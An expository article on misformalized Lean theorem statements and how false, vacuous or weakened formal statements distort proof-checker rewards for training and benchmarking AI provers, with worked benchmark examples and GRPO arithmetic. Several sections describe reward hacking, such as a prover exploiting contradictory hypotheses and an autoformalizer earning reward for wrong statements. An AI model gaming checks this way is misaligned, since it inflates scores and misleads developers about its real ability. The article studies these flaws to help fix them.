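# Misformalized theorem statements as a flaw in formally verified rewards

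## What a proof checker certifies and what it does not

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in the program's formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Developers of AI provers (systems that search for such proofs) use this result as the training reward and the test score, giving one point for a proof that passes and zero for one that fails.

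A reward based on a proof checker is unusually hard to exploit, because a proof that passes is almost certainly a correct proof of the formal statement. But that statement may not match the original problem. A person or a language model first has to translate the problem from ordinary mathematical language, and the proof assistant checks the proof only against that translation. A translation that the proof assistant accepts but that differs in meaning from the original is called a *misformalization*.

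### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Mathematicians can choose among several proof assistants, including Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar. Lean is the most popular, according to Thomas Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. In 2017, Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl took parts of its core library to start Mathlib, a separate library for mathematics. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib. An author can cite any of the theorems instead of proving it again, but the definitions matter more for misformalization because they determine what a formal statement means.

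A theorem in Lean has two parts. This very small one comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026):

```
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

Everything before `:=` is the *formal statement*. It takes two natural numbers a and b, assumes that a = b (the label h names this hypothesis), and concludes that b = a. Everything after `:=` is the proof, here a single instruction that reverses the equality in h. Mathematicians use "the theorem" for either part or for both together, but Lean separates them, and anyone who wants to know what a successful check means must do the same.

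According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean first translates the author's text into a much simpler core language. In that language a statement is a type, a proof is an object, and an object proves a statement if it has the right type. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks that the proof has the right type. It is deliberately small so that people can inspect it, and programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself, so that one can check another. Nothing outside the kernel has to be as reliable. A prover may guess, hallucinate lemma names and try ten thousand bad proofs without doing damage, as long as the kernel rejects them. This is a large part of why proof assistants suit AI systems so well.

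A file can contain a statement with a placeholder instead of a proof, and test collections for provers consist largely of such files. For the statement to compile, every symbol in it must be defined and the types must fit together. This is close to a grammar check, so a line of Lean can pass it and still be false or be about the wrong thing.

### Who writes the formal statements

Until recently, experts wrote nearly all formal mathematics by hand, which was slow. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years. In *autoformalization*, an AI system called an autoformalizer translates ordinary mathematics into formal mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an autoformalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

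Formalizing a theorem involves two tasks, writing a formal statement that captures what the informal theorem means and finding a proof of that statement. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes these tasks and notes that Lean can check the proof automatically. There is no such check that the statement captures the theorem's meaning, and Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, accordingly class autoformalization as a specification task more than a change of notation. Some mathematicians divide the work this way too. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes a "semi-autoformalization" in which a human guides the definitions and statements while the model writes the code.

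That kind of supervision is difficult when training a prover, because a prover needs far more problems than people can formalize or even read. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model turned about 1 million informal problems into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover.

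How often such translations keep their meaning depends on the model and the difficulty of the mathematics. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level items, on which the best agent's statements compiled in 61.8% of cases but matched the source in only 11.2%. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, therefore counts a formal statement as correct only if it compiles and is *faithful*, which means it has the same mathematical content as its informal source.

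### The formal reward

Write P for the informal problem, S for the formal statement and p for the proof that a prover submits. The *formal reward* is then

> r(S, p) = 1 if the kernel accepts p as a proof of S, and 0 otherwise.

Tests of provers use almost exactly this rule. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research conjectures written in Lean, a solution counts as correct if and only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no forbidden axioms. Training rewards are calculated in more varied ways. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines Lean's verdict on the whole proof with smaller rewards for individual steps. AlphaProof loses a point for every step it takes until it finishes, which favours short proofs. In each case, Lean is still checking whether the proof proves S.

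The developers want a proof of P, but P does not appear in the definition of r. This omission is easy to miss because S is usually named after P and placed beside it in the same file. Jana and colleagues explain that when an autoformalizer learns from Lean's pass/fail result, output that compiles but proves the wrong theorem is counted as a success in training.

The reward r measures what it should if S is faithful, but an unfaithful S can make r too high or too low, as a single famous theorem illustrates.

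### Fermat's Last Theorem, four ways

Pierre de Fermat asserted in the seventeenth century, and Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, offered readers of his blog a short Lean version, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Apart from his writing n ≥ 3 for 3 ≤ n, which means the same, it runs:

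```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The first line defines the name as a proposition, which is a statement with no proof attached. The second line gives the proposition that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. This compiles, but it is false because the natural numbers in Lean include zero. When a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0.

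This is a *false statement*, one that can be disproved even though the informal problem is correct. Its reward is 0 for every p. A prover that had Wiles's full argument would score 0, and its record would look the same as that of a prover too weak for the problem. AlphaProof also gets credit for disproofs during training, and a similar system could get that credit here by substituting three zeros and a 3.

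The repair is to require positive numbers:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Now S is faithful. The condition on c is redundant, since c cannot be zero if a is positive and the equation holds, but it does no harm. A reward of 1 is available, and earning it requires a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as it should.

Suppose next that the translator adds a condition too many, perhaps by carrying over a remark about small exponents from the surrounding text:

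```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → 3 ≤ n → n ≤ 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The hypotheses contradict each other, because no number is both at least 3 and at most 2. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the statement is true for a reason unrelated to Fermat's theorem. Logicians call such a statement *vacuous*. One line of Lean proves it, and the reward is 1. The same line would still work if the translator changed ≠ to =, which would make the conclusion the opposite of Fermat's.

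A last version keeps only the exponent 4:

```
∀ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a^4 + b^4 ≠ c^4
```

This version is true and not vacuous, but it is much weaker than the problem requires, which makes it a *weakened statement*. Fermat proved this case, and Mathlib contains a proof, so a prover can earn a reward of 1 by doing little more than citing it. Of the three faulty versions, a hurried reader is most likely to miss this one, because neither the theorem nor its proof looks wrong.

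The prover gets the same reward of 1 for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, a special case some 350 years old, or that 3 is greater than 2. It gets the same 0 for failing at a hard problem as for failing at an impossible one. A translator can make many other mistakes, but false, vacuous and weakened statements are enough to show that reward can be withheld from a prover that may deserve it or given for too little.

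### From the problem to the score

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, divide the route from a problem to a published result into five steps.

1. A textbook, a competition or a research paper supplies the informal problem P. It may already contain a mistake or an ambiguity, which no translation, however careful, will repair.
2. A person or an autoformalizer writes the formal statement S. Most defects arise at this step, the three authors report, and Buzzard's zeros slip in here.
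3. The prover receives S, with some instructions, and produces a candidate proof p.
4. **The kernel accepts or rejects p as a proof of S. This is the only step that the kernel covers.**
5. An evaluation program adds up the verdicts and reports a figure, such as the percentage of problems solved.

In training, the fifth step is to update the prover's weights instead of publishing a figure, and the other four steps are the same.

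The gap between steps 4 and 5 is partly a matter of wording. "The prover solved 90% of the competition problems" is about informal problems, but the kernel has certified only that the prover proved 90% of certain formal statements. Whether that result supports the claim about the informal problems depends on step 2.

The kernel cannot check that step, because P is written in natural language and the kernel can only handle objects in its own formal language. Jana and colleagues list four properties that a good formalization of a theorem and its proof should have. Lean mechanically certifies two of them, that the kernel accepts the code and that the proof has no gaps. The other two, that the statement means exactly what the source means and that the proof follows the source's argument, need a judge. The paper's reason is that the comparison is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle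 it in every case. This is true of comparing two arbitrary formal statements, but comparing a formal statement with an English text seems harder still, because the text has no formal meaning for an algorithm to work on until somebody assigns it one in step 2.

The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and leaves the second question to the reader. The chapter orders the available checks by strictness, from the tick marks in the editor to a tool called comparator, which builds a suspect proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the exact statement in a trusted file. Even with comparator, the chapter lists the absence of human error in the trusted statement among the remaining assumptions.

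Comparator guards against a separate family of faults, loopholes in proof acceptance: a proof with an admitted gap, an extra axiom that assumes the conclusion, or a software bug that lets a bad proof through. In each case, the system records that p proves S when it does not really do so. When a statement is misformalized, p does prove S, but S is the wrong statement.

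## Ways a formal statement can depart from its problem

A translator who gets a statement wrong may end up with one that nobody can prove or one that anybody can. Which it is depends on what the translator changed and on where in the statement the change falls. Most theorems have the form

> for every x, if H(x), then C(x),

where H stands for the hypotheses and C for the conclusion. A formal statement S is *stronger* than the problem P if P follows from S by a short argument, and *weaker* if S follows from P in the same way. (The argument has to be short because any true statement follows from any other if one may simply prove it from scratch.) If neither follows from the other, the two are *incomparable*.

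Dropping a hypothesis makes S stronger, because the conclusion has to hold for more values of x. Adding a hypothesis or dropping part of the conclusion makes S weaker.

| Change | S compared with P | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a hypothesis | Stronger | Often false, sometimes true and more general |
| Add a hypothesis | Weaker | True, and often easier |
| Drop part of the conclusion | Weaker | True, and often easier |
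| Make the hypotheses contradict each other | Vacuous | True whatever the conclusion |
| Use a wrong definition | Any of these, or incomparable | Unpredictable |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead sort defects by the stage at which they enter a benchmark and the repair they need. Fidelity issues arise when a problem is translated into a formal statement. Evaluation loopholes arise when software accepts a proof that it should reject. Maintenance issues arise as Lean and Mathlib change and copies of a benchmark multiply. The paper also counts mistakes in the original problems as maintenance issues.

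Most misformalizations are fidelity issues, which the paper divides into four kinds. Specification errors leave out content or impose the wrong constraints. Formalization errors misrepresent the content, for instance by using the wrong connective. Domain and definition errors involve the wrong type of object or the wrong Mathlib concept. Lean encoding errors come from the way Lean does arithmetic. Someone repairing a benchmark needs these categories to tell whether to add missing content or correct what is already there. The categories are less helpful for predicting rewards, because a single one can include both statements that are impossible to prove and statements with one-line proofs.

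### Missing hypotheses

Walter Rudin's analysis textbook sets Baire's theorem as an exercise. Given a nonempty complete metric space X and a sequence of dense open subsets, the reader must show that some point lies in all of them. (A subset is dense if it comes arbitrarily close to every point of the space.) ProofNet, a collection of 371 undergraduate exercises, includes it, and a Lean 4 copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, introduces the space like this:

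```
(X : Type*) [MetricSpace X] [CompleteSpace X]
```

The rest of the statement follows Rudin, but the translator left out "nonempty" (`[Nonempty X]` in Lean). The empty space is a complete metric space, and its only subset is open and dense but contains no points, so the statement is false.

Omitting a hypothesis usually makes a statement stronger and harder to prove, because the prover has less to work with and more cases to cover. Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead group missing hypotheses with dropped subgoals, as omissions that leave a statement valid but weaker than intended, and so easier to prove. Their description is right for dropped subgoals.

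One of the paper's examples is a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, which gives 997 points in a plane and asks for a proof that the segments joining them have at least 1991 different midpoints. The formal statement in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, at first did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the paper calls the statement "trivially false".

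The same version also mistakenly paired each point with itself, and the midpoint of a point and itself is that point. If the maintainers had only required the points to be distinct, they would have replaced a false statement with one weaker than the problem, because the prover could have counted the given points along with the midpoints. Their corrected version fixes both faults.

The idea that fewer constraints make a problem easier does hold when the constraints apply to something the prover has to find. Another ProofNet exercise concerns groups with 312 elements. The reader must show that such a group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup among those whose size is a power of p.) The formal conclusion begins

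```
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), ...
```

and never requires p to be prime or to divide 312. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who use this example in their instructions for model judges, point out that p = 1 is enough. The subgroup containing only the identity then qualifies, and it is normal in every group. The missing condition belonged to the conclusion, so losing it made the statement weaker. What matters is where the condition stood, and the label "missing constraint" does not settle that.

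### Missing conditions inside a hypothesis

A hypothesis can have conditions of its own, and omitting one of these weakens the theorem instead of strengthening it. For example, if the translator forgets Q in the hypothesis "every number with property Q behaves well", the hypothesis becomes more demanding, so fewer objects satisfy it, and possibly none.

An earlier CombiBench version of a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist shows how this happens. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word W in two letters, with minimal period N greater than 2ⁿ. It calls a finite word U ubiquitous if U can be extended by either letter on either side and each of the four results appears in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. In Lean, the hypotheses about the period were:

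```
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last line should mean that no smaller period exists. But N′ ranges over the natural numbers, including 0, and 0 is a period of every word under Mathlib's definition because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. hW' applied to 0 implies that 0 is not a period, so no word satisfies these hypotheses and the theorem is vacuous.

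Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a proof in which a model exploits the contradiction. The proof establishes that N is positive, applies hW' to 0, derives a contradiction and concludes the theorem, without using ubiquitous words at all. The kernel correctly accepts this proof. Restricting hW' to values of N′ greater than 0 is enough to repair the statement.

Using natural numbers where the problem has positive integers is a common version of this mistake, and the outcome can differ within a single theorem. FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 problems, includes one about a sequence a₁, a₂, … with the property that, for every positive integer n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n equals 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n always divides a_n. The formal version is:

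```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
  (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
  ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

The paper notes that n can be 0 here. This causes a problem in both the hypothesis and the conclusion. In Mathlib, 0 has an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the hypothesis equates an empty sum, which is 0, with 2⁰, which is 1. That is impossible, so the theorem is vacuous and trivial to prove. If a maintainer restricted only the hypothesis to positive n, the conclusion would still require 0 to divide a₀, which is true only if a₀ is 0. The hypothesis doesn't guarantee that, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove.

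Lean's arithmetic conventions cause similar accidents, because Lean gives subtraction and division a value even where ordinary mathematics does not. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, and any number divided by 0 is 0. Another FormalMATH problem compares the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The first set lies strictly inside the second, but in Lean's natural numbers the second lies strictly inside the first, because b² − 4b becomes 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3.

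### A mismatch that does no harm

Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook as their leading example of a missing hypothesis. Let V be a finite-dimensional vector space and T a linear map from V to W. The exercise is to find a subspace U of V that meets the null space of T only in 0, and whose image under T is the whole range of T. ProofNet's version, in the older Lean 3 syntax, calls the map L and lets V and W be any vector spaces over a field F. Its conclusion is:

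```
∃ U : submodule F V, U ⊓ L.ker = ⊥ ∧
  linear_map.range L = range (dom_restrict L U)
```

Finite dimension is missing, and the paper regards it as necessary for the theorem to hold. In fact the theorem is true without it:

1. Every subspace of a vector space has a complement, whatever the dimension. One takes a basis of the subspace and extends it to a basis of the whole space, which the axiom of choice permits even when the bases are infinite. The added vectors span the complement.
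2. Let U be a complement of the null space of L. By the definition of a complement, the two meet only in 0.
3. Any vector v in V is then a sum k + u, with k in the null space and u in U. Since L sends k to 0, L(v) = L(u), and so every value of L is already a value of L on U.

The formal statement is therefore true and only more general than the exercise. Applying it to a finite-dimensional V proves the exercise, so a proof of it deserves a reward of 1. The generality also doesn't make the proof harder, since a student would extend a basis in the same way in finite dimensions, and Mathlib has a lemma that complements exist in spaces of any dimension.

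By a strict standard, this statement is still not faithful, because it omits Axler's condition. For the reward, it matters more whether the statement is true, whether its proof yields the original result, and whether proving it takes about as much work. The Axler exercise meets all three conditions, as does the first Rudin exercise in the Hugging Face copy of the original ProofNet, which shows each formal statement beside its source. Rudin asks for a proof that r + x is irrational when r is a nonzero rational number and x is irrational. The translator dropped "nonzero", which this part of the exercise does not need.

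A change that narrows a statement can also be harmless. One problem in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, defines an operation a \* b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 \* 6 = 100. The version from the AI company Harmonic omits the operation and states the theorem as 2⁶ + 6² = 100. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this as an incorrect translation, but it spares the prover only one substitution.

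More general statements are not always harmless. Mathematicians often prove a special case of a theorem long before anyone can prove it in general, so a translator who drops the special condition may give the prover an open problem. It is also hard to tell from the text which omissions are safe. The missing "nonempty" in Baire's theorem looks less important than the missing dimension in Axler's exercise, but only the first omission makes the statement false.

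### Missing conclusions and extra assumptions

Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO has two parts. For a triangle with sides a, b and c, contestants had to prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is at least 0, and then determine when it equals 0. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. Their Lean code assumes that the three sides are positive and that each is shorter than the other two together, and it concludes only that the long expression is at least 0.

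This is a plain case of a weakened statement. The prover can earn full reward for work that would not have earned a contestant full marks. Harmonic's version writes d for the long expression and restores the second part:

```
0 ≤ d ∧ (d = 0 ↔ (a = b ∧ b = c))
```

Even this is not quite the task that contestants faced, because they had to discover that equality occurs only for equilateral triangles, whereas the prover can read that in the statement. Any problem that begins "determine" or "find" raises the same difficulty, because an ordinary theorem has to contain its answer. The miniF2F version of Problem 6 from 1981 doesn't give the answer away, but it departs further from the original problem. Contestants had to determine f(4, 1981) for a function f defined by recursion. The formal statement is only the formula that leads from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1), and somebody would still have to use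 it to get the value.

Translators can also weaken a theorem by assuming too much. In another exercise, Rudin takes a function f with a positive derivative on an interval and lets g be its inverse. The reader must prove that g is differentiable and that g′(f(x)) = 1/f′(x). ProofNet's version, in the Lean 4 copy, makes two assumptions about g, with `Set.Ioo a b` standing for the interval:

```
(hg : g = f⁻¹)
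(hg_diff : DifferentiableOn ℝ g (Set.Ioo a b))
```

The hypothesis hg_diff is identical to the first half of the conclusion, so that half follows immediately. The notation f⁻¹ prevents the prover from proving the second half.

### Wrong definitions

In a textbook, f⁻¹ can mean the inverse function or the reciprocal 1/f, depending on context. In Mathlib, for a function from the real numbers to the real numbers, it means the reciprocal. In ProofNet's exercise on the derivative of an inverse function g, g is therefore 1/f. The Lean formula, `deriv g x = 1 / deriv f x`, also evaluates the derivative of g at x instead of at f(x). If f(x) = x on the interval from 1 to 2, then g(x) = 1/x and its derivative is −1/x², but the theorem requires the derivative to be 1.

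The terms "stronger" and "weaker" aren't useful here because Rudin's exercise and the formal statement are about different functions. Proving or disproving one doesn't help with the other. The Lean code looks normal to a mathematician, and it type-checks.

ProofNet's treatment of perfect sets contains a subtler error. A set is perfect if it is closed and has no isolated points, so that each of its points has other points of the set arbitrarily close by. Rudin asks for a proof that every closed set in a separable metric space (one with a countable dense subset) is the union of a perfect set and a set that is at most countable. mathlib3's *Perfect Sets*, a page of documentation for the Lean 3 library, has a form of this result under its usual name, the Cantor–Bendixson theorem. But Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet came out, so ProofNet's authors wrote out their own.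 For P₁, the set that should be perfect, the formal conclusion requires:

```
IsClosed P₁ ∧ P₁ = {x | ClusterPt x (𝓟 P₁)}
```

In words, P₁ must be closed and equal to the set of its own cluster points. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced a corrected collection, ProofNet#, in which the statement uses Mathlib's newer predicate `Perfect`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues present the change as drift, where a library improves and an old encoding becomes outdated. They write that the two encodings are interchangeable on paper.

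ProofNet defines a perfect set as one that equals the set of its cluster points. This would be correct if "cluster point" had the meaning that many textbooks give it, which requires every neighbourhood of x to contain a point of the set other than x. Mathlib's *Lemmas on cluster and accumulation points* calls such a point an accumulation point. In Mathlib, x is a cluster point of a set if every neighbourhood of x meets the set, even if only at x itself. Every point of a set is therefore a cluster point of it, isolated or not, so every closed set equals the set of its cluster points, and ProofNet's "perfect" means only "closed".

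The theorem is then trivial, because the prover can take P₁ to be the whole of the given closed set and the countable set to be empty. Changing one word would have made ProofNet's definition correct, since Mathlib's *Derived set* has a lemma that a set is perfect exactly when it equals the set of its accumulation points. ProofNet# modernized the notation and also replaced the trivial statement with a nontrivial one.

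ProofNet has much the same confusion in another exercise, with the opposite result. Rudin asks for a proof that a metric space is separable if every infinite subset has a limit point, which is another name for an accumulation point. The formal hypothesis is:

```
hX : ∀ (A : Set X), Infinite A → ∃ (x : X), x ∈ closure A
```

The closure of A contains A, so any point of A will do for x, and the hypothesis holds in every metric space. The theorem therefore reduces to the claim that all metric spaces are separable, which is false for an uncountable set in which any two different points are at distance 1. Treating a point as its own neighbour makes this theorem false because the mistake is in a hypothesis, whereas in the Cantor–Bendixson exercise it was in the conclusion and made the theorem trivial to prove.

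### Problems that are wrong before translation

ProverBench is a set of 325 problems released with the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. One of them concerns the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Its informal text gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. The formal version is:

```
theorem general_solution_quadratic_equation (x y : ℤ) (u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
  x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4 * x * y →
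  x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n
```

Nothing in this statement relates u to y − 2x. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give this as another example of incomplete translation, just after the dropped equality case, but it has the opposite effect. Lean treats a variable in this position as "for every u", so the equation has to hold for all integers u. For example, x = 1 and y = 0 solve the original equation, but with u = 0 and n = 1 the theorem would then imply that 1 = 2 + √3. Defining u would not be enough, because the formal statement also requires the equation to hold for every n, whereas in the original problem each solution corresponds to some n.

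A translator who fixed both variables would still have a false theorem, because the source is wrong. Substituting y = u + 2x into the original equation gives the Pell equation u² − 3x² = 1, whose solution the paper gives as u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source swaps x and u. For the solution x = 1, y = 4, we have u = 2, so u + x√3 is 2 + √3, which is the first power of 2 + √3, while the source's x + u√3 is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

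The paper's formula needs one more adjustment before anyone could prove it for all integers. For x = 1 and y = 0, u is −2, so u + x√3 is negative, but every power of 2 + √3 is positive. The complete solution is u + x√3 = ±(2 + √3)ⁿ, where n is any integer, including negative integers.

*Formal Conjectures* classifies the causes of misformalized statements. Some are slips by the person writing the Lean code, such as missing brackets or a wrong quantifier. Others come from the source, which may contain mathematical mistakes or leave conventions unstated because experts know them. Statements can also change as the literature repeats them, usually through typing errors.

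When the source problem is mistaken, a translator has to choose between a faithful statement and one that gives a useful reward. Every attempt to prove an exact translation of the ProverBench problem would earn 0. If the translator corrects the mathematics, a prover can learn from the statement, but it will no longer match the printed problem, and anyone who later compares the two will have to work through the Pell equation to learn which is right.

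## What wrong statements do to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A prover learns from formal statements somebody else wrote and cannot correct the wrong ones. An autoformalizer is rewarded for statements it writes itself, so it can earn reward by writing wrong ones if the reward doesn't catch them.

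### How a group of attempts becomes an update

Many recent provers and autoformalizers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each problem, the method samples a group of attempts, rewards each one and compares it with the rest of its group. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, define the *advantage* of attempt i as

> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

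where r is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

The formal reward is either 0 or 1, so the advantage depends only on how many attempts succeed. For a group of eight, it works out like this:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
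|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalize |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success in a group and strongly discourages a lone failure. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the group gives no gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model's weights). Developers often discard such groups in advance. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made 14 attempts at each problem before training their autoformalizer and dropped the problems whose rewards did not vary.

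With a faithful statement, the successful attempts prove the intended theorem, and the update does what the developers want.

A false statement has no proof, so if the checker is sound, every attempt fails and the prover wastes computing time without learning anything. If a flaw in the checker let a bad proof through, that rare success would get the largest advantage in the table, and training would harm the prover by reinforcing its use of the flaw.

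The effect of a vacuous statement changes during training. At first, only one attempt in eight may use the contradiction in the hypotheses. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, which strongly reinforces looking for contradictions. Later, seven attempts may use the contradiction while the eighth tries to prove the actual conclusion and fails, and training then strongly penalizes the eighth. Once every attempt uses the contradiction, the statement has no further effect.

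A weakened statement behaves like any other problem of the same difficulty, and the rewards contain no sign that anything is wrong. The prover learns to prove the weaker statement but gets no practice on the part the translator left out, such as the equality case in the IMO problem about triangles.

Filtering by pass rate removes only some of these statements. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for Meituan's 560-billion-parameter prover. Reinforcement learning uses only problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. Problems that it always solves for two or more rounds leave the pool, while those that it never solves stay for later rounds. A vacuous statement should therefore drop out soon. A false statement stays in the pool and uses up attempts in every round, although it is never used in an update. A weakened statement passes the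 filter until the prover solves it every time.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A developer would see little of this in the overall pass rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements, 300 of them wrong, and a single attempt has the same chance of success on every statement of the same kind. The last column gives the expected number of statements on which a group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures.

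| Kind of statement | Number | Chance of success | Expected rewards | Groups with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 700 | 40% | 280 | 688 |
| False | 150 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Weakened | 100 | 70% | 70 | 94 |
| Vacuous | 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 17 |
| All | 1,000 | 39.75% | 397.5 | 799 |

Of the 397.5 rewards, 117.5, or about 30%, are for proofs of the wrong theorem. A developer who compared the observed pass rate of 39.75% with the prover's true rate of 40% on faithful statements would still think the data were fine, because the two rates are nearly equal.

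The two figures agree because the errors cancel. If all 1,000 statements were faithful and equally hard, the prover would earn 400 rewards. The false statements remove 60 of these, and the weakened and vacuous ones add 57.5.

This balance is fragile. Suppose the developer repairs the 150 false statements, and the prover then solves 40% of them. The observed rate rises to 45.75%, which is further from the true rate than before. Suppose instead that training raises the success rate to 90% on the weakened statements and 100% on the vacuous ones, and changes nothing else. The observed rate rises to 42%, and the developer sees progress although the prover is no better at the intended problems.

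Wrong statements make up a smaller share of the updates than of the rewards. They account for 111 of the 799 groups with a gradient, or about 14%, mainly because the prover solves most of the vacuous statements in all eight attempts, which leaves no gradient. In a real training set, statements of each kind would vary in difficulty. Some faithful problems would be hopeless and others trivial, so fewer faithful groups would have a gradient and the share of wrong ones could be higher.

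### Repairing twenty statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured part of this effect on real problems. They picked 20 statements from four datasets, each with a defect that a program had confirmed, and corrected them by hand. They then ran two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, on both versions. Neither solved any of the original statements, but DeepSeek-Prover solved three of the corrected ones and Kimina-Prover solved two.

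Both provers scored zero on the 20 original statements because those statements were unprovable. After repair, the provers solved only two or three, so the errors had lowered their benchmark scores by only that many problems. The other 17 or 18 were still too hard for them. The invented example was generous in assuming that the prover solved repaired statements as often as any others. With only 20 problems, the difference between the two provers is not meaningful.

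The same paper reports the opposite effect for weakened statements. When the researchers replaced ProofNet's weakened statements with the corrected ones in ProofNet#, the pass rates of the provers they tested fell. They conclude that the two effects can partly cancel within a benchmark, so nobody can rely on its overall pass rate without checking the individual items.

### Why noisy statements can still train a strong prover

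There is a good argument that misformalized statements don't matter much for training. A proof of the wrong theorem is still a correct proof, and a prover needs to learn to prove whatever statement it is given, so the proof is useful practice whether or not the statement matches the original exercise. GRPO also compares attempts only with other attempts at the same statement, so an easy reward on a vacuous statement does not reduce the credit given to an attempt at a faithful one.

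Early evidence shows that a prover can improve by training on statements from a translator that is usually wrong. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Yuhuai Wu, Albert Jiang and colleagues had a language model translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. They judged 25.3% of the translations perfect. They then trained an existing prover on proofs it had found for statements translated this way, and its score on miniF2F rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. LongCat-Flash-Prover has since reached 97.1% on the miniF2F test problems.

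The training used only proofs that Isabelle accepted, and a translation that is false or does not compile never yields one. The only mistranslations that got through were those that could still be proved, so it does not follow that three quarters of the proofs were of wrong theorems.

Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof on an average of about 80 formal versions of each informal problem. Having so many versions makes it more likely that at least one is faithful, but the model that translates the problem may make the same error in all of them. AlphaProof can also learn from false statements because it is rewarded for disproofs, and it tries to disprove the statement in half of its attempts during the main training.

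The paper's supplement lists the weights the scheduler uses to choose which statement to attempt next: 1 for statements classed as "interesting", 0.1 for undecided ones, 0.001 for fully proved ones, and 0 for disproved ones. The scheduler doesn't need anyone to check whether a statement is faithful. It stops choosing a false statement once the system has disproved it, and once the system has fully proved a vacuous statement, the scheduler is a thousand times less likely to choose it than an interesting one.

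False statements that are hard to disprove are more of a problem. The search budget for a statement starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% with each failure until it reaches the limit of 16,000 after 27 failures. A false statement whose smallest counterexample is very large could therefore use a lot of computing time, as could a true statement that is too hard for the system to prove.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, including the hardest one. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry, it reached the score of a silver medallist. This is strong evidence that a prover can do well despite training on noisy statements. Measuring how much the noise hurt performance would require a second AlphaProof trained on cleaner statements.

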